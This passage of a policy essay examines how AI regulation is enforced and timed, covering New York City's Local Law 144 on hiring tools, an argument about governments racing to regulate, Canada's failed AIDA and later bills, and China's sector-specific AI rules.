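DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline would have had a limited effect, because applicants to the hospital have no way of knowing that Shortlist scored them.

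DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers posted the results. These cases were easy to check because the audits were already online, so null compliance can't explain why DCWP missed so much. According to the Comptroller, DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

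Wright and colleagues thought that Local Law 144 gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. Both views have some support. Unlike the Fair Workweek Law, Local Law 144 contains no right to inspect employers and no duty to keep records. But the department's commissioner has a general power to issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes, and nothing in Local Law 144 stops the department from looking for violations itself.

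DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

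Limited resources are a reasonable defence, but a lack of evidence is a poor one. Applicants can't see the tools, so a department that waits for complaints would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

The law therefore scores low on enforceability, though this could improve without any change to the text. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been DCWP's commissioner since early 2026, and WilmerHale reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More inspectors would find more bad audits, but before fining an employer that had published nothing, they would still have to establish how that employer weighs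 a score. Wright and colleagues would solve this by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it.

### A law that lasted

Local Law 144 does much better on durability. It took effect on 1 January 2023, as planned, but DCWP had already postponed enforcement to 15 April because of the volume of public comments on its draft rules (Epstein Becker Green). After a second postponement, DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, six months late. The Council has not repealed the law or changed its main duties since passing it in 2021.

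The delay also improved the rules in some ways. The statute required an audit but contained no formula. DCWP published a first draft of the rules in September 2022, rewrote it twice in response to comments, and added the worked examples and a stricter definition of an independent auditor. A postponement can therefore count against a law's durability and still make its rules more technically detailed.

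But the same rules contain the weighting test that lets the hospital avoid an audit. An employer can easily apply this precise definition, but an inspector can't, because it depends on what happens inside the employer's hiring process. The test may also have helped the law survive, since employers have little reason to lobby to repeal a law they can so easily avoid.

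## The argument that racing weakens rules, premise by premise

The argument that status competition weakens AI laws has four premises:

1. Governments value being the first to regulate AI, apart from any good the law does.
2. This makes them legislate sooner, or deliberate less, than they otherwise would.
3. With less deliberation, legislators write duties that are vaguer or fit the technology badly.
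4. Governments don't repair these defects later.

If all four premises hold, a government that races ends up with a weaker law than it would have written without rivals. The comparison has to be with the same government, because a country with few technical experts might write a poor AI law at any speed. The argument leaves out governments that soften their rules to attract investors, which is a separate way for competition to weaken a law.

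Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs all four. If the first has an 80% chance of being true, and each later one has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### Why governments might hurry or wait

Officials clearly like to announce firsts, but the argument holds only if they would accept a worse law to do so, and they might not. A government that wants admiration has a reason to write an ambitious law, because others may then measure their own laws against it. If the EU demanded strict bias tests for Shortlist, a Canadian minister who proposed looser ones would have to explain why Canadians deserved less protection.

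The GDPR is the obvious example of such a benchmark. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) calls it an influential model for Brazil, China, Japan and some US states. But the GDPR was the EU's second attempt, replacing a weaker 1995 directive that member states had applied for 14 years before the EU began work on the new law in 2012. The GDPR is therefore better evidence that other governments copy demanding laws than that they copy early ones.

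Rivalry may not make governments hurry either. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of economic theory on how people learn from each other's choices, explains why people often delay an irreversible decision when they can watch others make it. Whoever acts early gives everyone else useful information for free, so people can wait longer than is good for the group. Canada could likewise wait to see how the EU's rules on hiring software work and copy only the good ones.

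This reason to wait is weaker for governments because status goes mainly to whoever acts first, and because a parliament can amend a law, so passing one is less final than the decisions in these models. Rivalry probably speeds up some governments and slows down others. South Korea's law is a useful test, because legislators there could have waited for the EU's results but didn't.

### Early laws and hasty laws

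Legislating sooner and deliberating less are different problems. A law is early if it comes when the technology is young, and hasty if legislators spend too little time on it. In July 2014 the British Parliament took four days to pass the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which let the government require phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Phones were more than a century old by then, so the law was hasty but not early.

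The EU AI Act is closer to the opposite case, since more than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the final law. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one expert pointed out that many people saw the Act as rushed and too early even though it took years to draft. Legislators also had less time for the chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late, than for the rest of the Act.

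Flaws that come from legislating early, before anyone can know the relevant facts, are different from flaws that come from haste, when legislators could have found out the facts but didn't. In April 2021 the Commission could not have learned from any hearing how many people would be using chatbots two years later. New York's councillors, however, could have asked a few recruiters that year how they combine a program's score with their own judgement, and might then have seen how easily an employer could avoid an audit.

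Percy and colleagues thought AI regulation was moving fast enough to raise the risk of ineffective rules. The OECD issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted its directive 15 years later. For AI, the OECD's principles came in 2019 and the European Commission's proposal in 2021. They estimated that the AI debate had moved twice as fast, after allowing that the OECD was perhaps late on data protection and early on AI.

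That comparison sets an adopted law against a proposal. The gap to the AI Act's adoption in 2024 is five years, still much shorter than 15. But the gap shows how soon the law followed the first principles, and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone worked on it. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Playtech, a gambling software company, and the paper favours giving more attention to alternatives to regulation.

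### Speed and the quality of laws

Deliberation could improve a law because officials can try a draft definition on real products, and someone at a hearing may point out a case it misses. Legislators who run out of time can write "appropriate testing" and let a ministry work out what that means, which makes Canada's bill a good test of this premise.

But deliberation also gives companies time to lobby for exemptions and parties time to settle their disagreements with vague wording. In New York, months of rule-making produced the weighting test as well as the precise audit formula.

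There are too few AI laws for a statistical study, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary legislation. Researchers who study it usually treat early or frequent amendment as a sign that a law is of poor quality.

Corruption Research Center Budapest's *A magyar törvényhozás minősége 1998-2012* (2014), a preliminary report on the quality of Hungarian law-making, used parliamentary records to count the days between a bill's introduction and the law's publication. The average was 41 days in 2010–2012, after Viktor Orbán returned to power, compared with 56 to 84 days under earlier governments since 1998. The report also found that parliament amended 55 of the 211 laws published in 2011 (26.1%) within a year. For earlier periods back to 2006, the share was between 4.3% and 17.1%.

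The researchers concluded that faster law-making had made the law less stable. They may be right, but the jump came only in 2011. Parliament amended 11.3% of the laws from the second half of 2010 within a year, not much more than the 9.2% for 2009, although the same government was already in office. Hungary also adopted a new constitution in April 2011, so parliament had to change many laws however carefully it had written them. And because the report compares whole periods, it can't show that the laws parliament passed fastest were the ones it had to amend.

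The Legislative Stability Index counts the passages of a law that parliament amends before the next election, so a higher score means a less stable law. A Hungarian tax law from 1996 scores 34 because parliament amended it in 34 places. Its developers compared 738 Hungarian laws from 1990 to 2014 and found no significant link between a law's score and the number of days from its introduction to its adoption. Longer laws scored higher, and laws that needed a two-thirds majority scored lower. However, the analysis included only laws that parliament had amended at least once, so it can't be used to determine whether quickly passed laws are more likely to need amending in the first place.

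*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) looks at preparation more directly. An impact assessment is a study of a proposed law's likely costs and benefits, ideally with input from the people the law would affect. Brenner and Fazekas followed 2,660 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the UK passed between 2006 and 2012. To compare how long the laws lasted before their first amendment, they used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live.

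Laws with an impact assessment were first amended at a 32% to 42% lower rate, depending on which other factors the model included. When Brenner and Fazekas counted repeated amendments as well, the rate was 28% to 49% lower. Each doubling of the days a law spent in parliament was associated with a roughly 7% higher rate of first amendment, though that result is statistically weak. Brenner and Fazekas suggest that a long debate may be a sign of a controversial law.

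The study doesn't claim that the assessments caused the stability, since nobody assigned them at random. Governments can exempt emergency measures, so the laws without an assessment probably include many that were hasty in other ways. The study also counts thorough and perfunctory assessments the same. Still, these results suggest that preparation matters more than the number of days a bill spends in parliament, which makes sense if governments do much of their thinking before they introduce a bill.

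All three studies have a deeper problem: an amendment can be a sign of learning as well as error. If legislators amend a law on hiring software to add a better bias test that researchers have just developed, the change counts against the law as much as correcting a careless definition would. China's frequent revisions of its AI rules could likewise reflect either one. An amendment may also reflect nothing more than an election. Among laws without an impact assessment, Brenner and Fazekas found a 30% higher rate of amendment after power had moved between left and right.

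However, a bad law that nobody amends looks stable. New York's Local Law 144 would score well on any of these measures despite its poor enforcement. The studies therefore provide some evidence about durability but very little about enforceability or technical depth.

### Repairing an early law

The harm from racing could last, because governments may not reliably fix bad laws. Legislators move on to other subjects, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may not want to pay again for a better one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed rules for a new technology "risk freezing early assumptions into law". In Brenner and Fazekas's data, the chance of a first amendment was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply, so a law that isn't amended in its first few years may stay unchanged for a long time. Data protection fits this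 pattern, since the EU took 23 years to go from adopting its directive to enforcing the GDPR.

Giving a law an expiry date can make legislators more likely to fix its flaws. The British act of 2014 was due to expire at the end of 2016, so Parliament had to revisit the subject and passed a replacement in time. Colorado's AI law had no expiry date, but the legislature still revisited it before it began to apply.

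Early rules may also help officials learn how to write better ones. An inspector who has read fifty audits of programs like Shortlist will know which figures to ask for, and officials can't get that experience by waiting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly argue that the first AI rules should produce evidence. They agree that policy should rest on evidence, but point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to produce evidence through regulation.

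This is a good argument for early laws that give officials information, but not for early laws in general. Under New York's law, the city found out little about employers that published nothing, and after two years of enforcement the department had not learned to spot the problems in the audits it could read.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow". In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have influenced how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later everyone could see these problems, but whole economies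 depended on cars.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting wouldn't solve this. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also saw competition as an obstacle to changing course. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he thought rival companies or countries tend to compete over improving one version of a technology and stop looking at alternatives.

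He was writing about technologies, but his advice applies fairly well to laws. For example, a bias test is easier to correct in a ministry's decree than in a statute. The danger he saw in competition may also apply if governments racing to regulate all copy the same early design.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in the argument. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, for instance to monitor the technology and keep alternatives available. To decide how much to spend, a government has to estimate how bad the mistakes might be, and Collingridge had said that such predictions were impossible. Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars.

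AI regulation includes both situations. Hiring software is more like the electric car, because regulators had decades of experience with hiring discrimination before the software existed. When the Commission made its proposal, general-purpose models were much more like the car in 1908. If these comparisons hold, acting early carries less risk for hiring software than for general-purpose models, even within the same law.

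### A timing example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on repairing a law that fits the technology badly. Suppose AI hiring tools cause 10 units of harm a year for ten years. Once it passes, a law that fits well removes 80% of the harm, and one that fits badly removes 20%. A law passed now has a 0.5 chance of fitting well. If the government waits two years and learns more, the chance rises to 0.9.

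Acting now prevents an average of 50% of the harm (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%), which is 5 units a year for ten years. Waiting prevents an average of 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), which is 7.4 units a year, but only for eight years. If the government acts now and is certain to replace the law after two years with one as good as it would have passed by waiting, it prevents 5 units a year for two years and 7.4 units a year for the other eight.

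| Choice | Chance that the law fits | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never revise | 0.5 | 50 units |
| Wait two years | 0.9 | 59.2 units |
| Act now and revise after two years | 0.5, then 0.9 | 69.2 units |

Revision is worth 19.2 units, so if its probability is *p*, acting now prevents 50 + 19.2*p* units on average. This is more than 59.2 if *p* is above about 48%. If the government revises only a law that fits badly, as a sensible one would, revision is worth 21.6 units and the threshold falls to about 43%.

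In Brenner and Fazekas's data, parliaments amended 591 of the 2,660 laws (22%) at least once. That is well below either threshold, but the figures aren't really comparable. The study ended in 2012, so it followed some laws for only a few months. Parliaments presumably amend bad laws more often than good ones, and many of the amendments must have been much smaller than the complete repair in the example.

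The same numbers can illustrate the difference between an early law and a hasty one. Suppose the government spends another six months on the draft and raises the chance of fitting from 0.5 to 0.6. The law then prevents 5.6 units a year for nine and a half years, or 53.2 units, which is more than it would prevent if passed immediately. The worst option is to pass the law now but postpone its duties for two years. Without revision, that law prevents only 40 units, because its rules are no more likely to fit and they take effect two years later. To avoid this, the government has to use the two years to improve the rules.

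The example leaves out a great deal:

- The harm may grow, or become much harder to stop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread.
- Complying with a law costs money, and complying with two versions costs more.
- Waiting may take longer than planned. With these numbers, a delay of more than about three and a quarter years is worse than acting now and never revising.
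- Officials may learn faster with a law in force than without one, which would make acting now more attractive.
- Other governments may copy the law, good or bad.

### Economic models of when to regulate

Economists have modeled this kind of choice more carefully, though mostly to study how fast a technology should spread rather than when to pass a law. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine a technology that makes the economy grow faster but might turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have already adopted it won't be able to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If a disaster would do great damage, technologies that improve faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power. When the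 government can't set a separate tax for each industry, it may help to ban the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk falls.

In their model, society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people find out about harms only by using AI, and he gets nearly the opposite result. Suppose an AI product brings 10 units of benefit per period and has a 60% chance of also doing 20 units of damage. If everyone uses it for one period, the expected loss is 2 units (10 − 0.6 × 20), but by the end everyone knows whether it is harmful. The government withdraws it if it is. There is a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case people gain 10 units in the next period. The expected gain from that next period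 is 4 units, or 3.6 if future benefits count for a tenth less, so trying the product gains 1.6 units overall.

The answer changes if the government can't withdraw the product, because the next period then also has an expected loss of 2 units, and full adoption loses 3.8 units in total. Gans finds that in some such cases partial adoption is the best way to begin. An employer can stop using Shortlist tomorrow, so his model supports letting employers use it, provided that someone collects the results. It gives less support for releasing a powerful AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

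In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both ways of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as new evidence arrives. The cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it stands to gain.

These models tend to support early laws, as long as those laws are easy to adjust, and none of them implies that governments should put off legislating. In the timing example, the technology keeps spreading while the government waits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns while the technology is held back, which requires somebody to have the legal power to restrain it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap also has to exist before a company can exceed it.

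But in the models, the regulator also responds to new evidence immediately and correctly. That is equivalent to a 100% chance of revision in the timing example, so we can't use the models to judge whether a real legislature's chance would reach 48%.

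## Canada's AIDA and the problem of rules left for later

With AIDA, the Canadian government asked Parliament to approve duties that officials would define later. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister for industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022, 14 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The bill then spent almost 31 months in Parliament. The government seems to have written it quickly, but Parliament did not rush to pass it, so it is a useful test of the argument about haste.

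### What the bill required

AIDA was one of three acts in Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains all three.

AIDA would have required Shortlist's maker to work out whether the program was a "high-impact" system. If it was, the company would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, and keep records. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the program, and tell the minister if using it caused "material harm" or was likely to.

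The bill defined "biased output" fairly clearly as output that treats someone worse, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Sex is one of those grounds, so marking down applicants for employment gaps would probably count.

The minister could demand a company's records, make it pay for an audit, and order it to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could delegate most of these powers to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would be a senior official in the minister's own department. Courts could fine a company that neglected its duties up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then seriously injured someone, the maximum was C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could go to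 prison for almost five years.

These are strong powers and large fines. But the government left a great deal to regulations:

- the criteria that make a system "high-impact"
- the meaning of "material harm"
- the details of the records a company must keep
- the qualifications an auditor needs
- the whole scheme of administrative penalties, which are fines that a company can receive without a criminal trial

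The cabinet would also choose the date on which AIDA took effect.

The missing criteria mattered most, because most of the duties applied only to high-impact systems. In March 2023 Elizabeth May, the leader of the Green Party, complained in the House of Commons that the definition was circular, because a high-impact system was one that met the criteria for a high-impact system, and nobody had written the criteria. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer, thought the government had left everything of substance about the scope of the private-sector rules to future regulations. Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada*, found the bill hard to understand fully for much the same reason.

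The scope that the bill did set was also fairly narrow. It exempted government institutions, and its main duties covered only trade between provinces or with other countries. A company that sold a rival to Shortlist only within Ontario might have had none of those duties.

### Two years to write the rest

The Government of Canada responded to the criticism in March 2023, nine months after introducing the bill. Its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* allowed six months to consult people about the regulations, 12 to draft them, three to consult on the draft, and three more before they took effect. AIDA would therefore start two years after the bill became law, and no sooner than 2025. Even then, the commissioner would begin by educating and helping companies and take on enforcement gradually.

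The government also argued that defining "high-impact" later, by regulation, could identify the right systems more precisely, fit with foreign laws such as the EU's, and let the definition change along with the technology. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced the bill, and under AIDA as first written, the cabinet could have classed chatbots as high-impact without going back to Parliament.

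In *Planned Obsolescence*, written for CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) wanted the criteria in the statute itself. The companion document had no legal force, and they thought it unreasonable to make a small business read three documents to find out whether the law covered it. They also counted nine defined terms in AIDA and 44 in the EU's proposal. The count is a crude measure of quality, since the EU's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models despite its 44 definitions.

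Their main objection is hard to answer for hiring software, though. The European Commission had put such software on its high-risk list in April 2021, and the companion document named it among the systems that interested the Canadian government. Officials evidently expected to cover programs like Shortlist, so they could have listed hiring software in the bill.

### The minister's amendments

The House approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to its industry committee. On 26 September Champagne told the committee which parts the government might amend, but did not provide the wording. Two days later the committee voted to demand the drafts. Sookman (2023) recounts in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that Champagne supplied the text only after this demand.

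The amendments to AIDA came on 28 November, 17 months after the bill. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023) sent a guide to them with Champagne's letter. The department wrote that many people had asked which systems the law would cover, and it proposed a list of seven uses: hiring, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing.

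| Question about Shortlist | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it high-impact? | Regulations would decide | Yes, because hiring is on the list |
| What if it runs on another company's large language model? | No specific duties for the model's provider | The provider has duties of its own |
| Who can investigate its maker? | The minister, or an official the minister chooses | The commissioner, who can enter premises and test systems |
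| Who can order its maker to fix it? | The minister, or an official the minister chooses | The minister |
| How must its maker assess the risks? | Regulations would decide | Regulations would decide |

The cabinet could still add a use to the list or remove one by regulation, after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether another law already dealt with it. ISED noted that Canada's law on transporting dangerous goods works similarly. This approach largely removes the government's earlier reason for leaving the term undefined, because Parliament could decide which systems the law covered on the first day and let the cabinet update the list afterwards.

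The amendments improved technical depth much less. A company would have had to meet nine requirements before releasing a general-purpose system, and eight of them depended at least partly on regulations that had not yet been written. The ninth required the company to test whether its safety measures worked, but the amendments did not specify which test to use.

The amendments fully adopted only one of the three changes Liauw and Krishnamurthy had asked for, a definition of "high-impact" in the law. The commissioner gained more powers but stayed inside ISED. Government bodies remained exempt, though a company that sold AI to the police or courts would have had to comply.

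Businesses still had complaints. In March 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a definition of AI closer to the OECD's. Its suggested wording was nearly identical to what Champagne had proposed three months earlier, which may show how hard the bill had become to follow through so many amendments.

### How far haste explains the gaps

The best evidence of haste predates the bill's introduction in June 2022. The privacy parts of C-27 revised an earlier bill, C-11, which contained no AI act and died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The government therefore probably wrote AIDA in about ten months, although officials may have started earlier. It held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it, and the bill surprised many Canadian AI researchers. ISED later held more than 300 meetings about C-27, all by invitation, but critics counted only nine with civil society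 groups.

Some of AIDA's gaps look like the result of haste and others of legislating early. Leaving hiring out of the text was avoidable, because officials could have found out in 2022 that employers use software to rank applicants and that these programs can be biased. The companion document mentions a large company whose résumé-screening system discriminated against women. The lack of rules for general-purpose systems is easier to excuse, because few people in June 2022 expected chatbots to spread so quickly. ISED also wrote that there had been no international consensus on key concepts when it introduced the bill. That fairly explains an imperfect definition of AI, but it also suggests that Canada could have waited.

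The government may have been hurrying because it wanted to be first, and it did emphasize leadership. The companion document calls Canada a world leader in AI and the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, in 2017. Champagne ended his letter by urging the committee to pass a bill that "continues to position Canada as a world leader in responsible AI".

But most of the letter was about other things. Champagne argued that without a law, AI would spread unregulated for years, Canadians would not trust it, and investors would go elsewhere. The government also wanted its rules to fit with the EU's, which would be a strange goal if it were mainly trying to outdo the EU. These documents suggest that status was one motive among several. They don't show that Canada brought the bill forward because of another government's plans.

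AIDA was before Parliament for 31 months, but MPs spent little of that time on its text. Champagne first appeared at the committee after 15 months, and the committee did not have his amendments until two months later. It began its clause-by-clause review in April 2024, starting with the privacy part, and had not reached AIDA when the session ended. More time would have been of limited help, because MPs could not examine regulations that nobody had drafted.

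So a bill can be hasty even if Parliament spends years on it, which fits Brenner and Fazekas's results on preparation. Still, the delay did some good, because it led to the list of high-impact uses and the duties for general-purpose systems. The government was at least willing to fix its bill while it was still before Parliament.

### Privacy reform, a minority government and a double role

AIDA was part of a privacy bill, C-27, which could explain why it was introduced early and then progressed slowly. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Canada because it considers Canadian privacy law adequate, and it was due to reassess that judgement. As Charland and colleagues explain, Canada's privacy commissioner and a parliamentary committee had also been calling for reform for years. The government therefore had good reasons to introduce C-27 in 2022 that were unrelated to leading the world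 on AI. AIDA then had to wait while MPs argued about privacy. Many critics wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from the bill. A separate AI bill would have received more attention, though it might not have passed either.

The governing Liberals also lacked a majority, so they needed other parties' votes to move the bill through the House and its committees. This gave the committee more power to demand Champagne's amendments. In autumn 2024 a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House. C-27 died when the session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. These events explain why AIDA never became law, but they can't explain why it was vague in June 2022.

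ISED's double role is a better explanation for that. The department exists partly to attract investment and help Canadian companies grow, and under AIDA it would also have policed them. Liauw and Krishnamurthy contrasted ISED with the privacy commissioner, who is independent and reports to Parliament. They also cited OECD guidance that regulators should be separate from government and have no competing goals. ISED acknowledged in 2023 that some people feared a conflict of interest.

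A department with this double role may prefer broad duties that it can tighten or relax later, however much time it has. It may also hurry because it worries about Canadian companies falling behind. The effects of the double role and of haste are therefore hard to separate using AIDA alone. Canada's later bills help, because the government wrote them after seeing what had gone wrong.

### Canadian policy after AIDA

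In September 2023, while the bill was still in committee, ISED published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or run advanced generative AI systems. Companies that signed it agreed, among other things, to assess risks and test their systems before release, but no authority can fine them for breaking the code. ISED meant the code to apply until AIDA's binding rules were ready, but those rules were never finished.

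Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All", a new national strategy, on 4 June 2026. It is a government programme rather than a law. The government also introduced two digital bills that month, but neither is a general AI law. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes the strategy and both bills.

Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Bill C-34 would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Ridder that the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the details were worked out.

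Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that C-34 leaves dozens of important questions to regulations and relies on a Digital Safety Commission that does not exist yet. Leaving so much to later regulations was also the main criticism of AIDA. An MP said that settling everything in the text would take 1,500 pages, but Geist was unconvinced. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's own estimates, appointing the commission and making rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. Geist raised the issue again in his testimony, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, at the start of December 2026, when the bill was in committee.

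Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the privacy law for businesses. It contains nothing like AIDA, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out. But it would give people some rights over automated decisions and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

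C-36 would also move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the independent privacy commissioner to the new commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that this commission would report to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investors to Canada. In September Solomon promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). That promise doesn't really answer OpenMedia's objection, because a regulator that can impose large fines can still be too close to a minister who wants the industry to grow.

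The House had not begun its main debate on C-36 when Parliament's record of the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), was last updated over the summer. In late October, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (Geist, 2026) still listed privacy reform among the subjects before Parliament. Parliament Audit reports that the law isn't expected to take effect until about 2030.

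In 2026 the government had four years of criticism of AIDA to learn from, but it still left much of C-34 to regulations, and in C-36 it again put enforcement close to a minister who promotes the industry. This suggests that both practices are habits of Canadian governments more than effects of a race to regulate AI. C-36 is the better evidence, because ministers have been trying to pass something like it for almost six years, while Geist thinks the government is rushing C-34 too.

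Ottawa has become more cautious about scope and now regulates particular problems instead of AI in general, but it has been less careful about finishing the rules before asking Parliament to vote on them. The gap left by AIDA's failure is smaller than it first appears. Even if Parliament had passed AIDA in January 2025, its first duties would have taken effect in January 2027 at the earliest under the government's two-year timetable, so none would have applied by December 2026.

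The gap for hiring software will probably widen from then on. A woman Shortlist marks down can complain to a human rights commission, but the companion document acknowledged that people may never find out that an AI system was biased against them. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. She would learn from the advertisement that a program had ranked her, but not that it had ranked her lower for taking time off.

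## China's early, narrow and often revised rules

Unlike Canada's single bill, China's separate rules for each kind of AI took effect, and regulators added to them when they fell short. Most come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. The CAC and the ministries that co-sign its rules can issue them without a legislative vote, so they can act within months.

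### From news feeds to AI companions

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover software that chooses what people see in news feeds, online shops and search results. Users can switch the recommendations off, and platforms must adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to suit official priorities. The rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on AI-generated or AI-edited content that might mislead people.

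The CAC signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Sheehan explains, officials soon decided that rules designed for deepfakes didn't suit chatbots. They wrote separate rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files, and a mandatory standard sets the size of visible labels. On an image, the height of the letters must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side.

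The government added more rules in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI for the first time, though mainly to promote research and call for better monitoring of risks. Measures issued in March require organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The companion rules, which took effect on 15 July, cover services that imitate a person's character and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user seems suicidal.

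None of these narrow rules deals specifically with hiring software, so they would give little help to a woman whom Shortlist marked down. The 2022 rules let users of an online service demand an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects their interests, but the employer is Shortlist's user. China's 2021 privacy law would help her more, because it gives people a similar right over automated decisions in general.

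### Were Chinese officials racing?

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that the first two sets of rules grew out of domestic disputes. The earliest concerned Toutiao, which by 2016 was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and shouldn't try to teach its users values. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let an algorithm decide what to feature. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, attacked the idea within weeks, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

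Worry about deepfakes began in February 2019, when someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese app store, and users worried about their privacy. The CAC issued rules on online video and audio in November. The rules banned using deep learning to make fake news and required labels, but didn't make clear which applications they covered. Sheehan writes that the regulation traded specificity for speed.

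In September 2020, a magazine reported that the algorithms of two food delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and some died. The article went viral. China's rules on recommendation algorithms later required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and people who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason.

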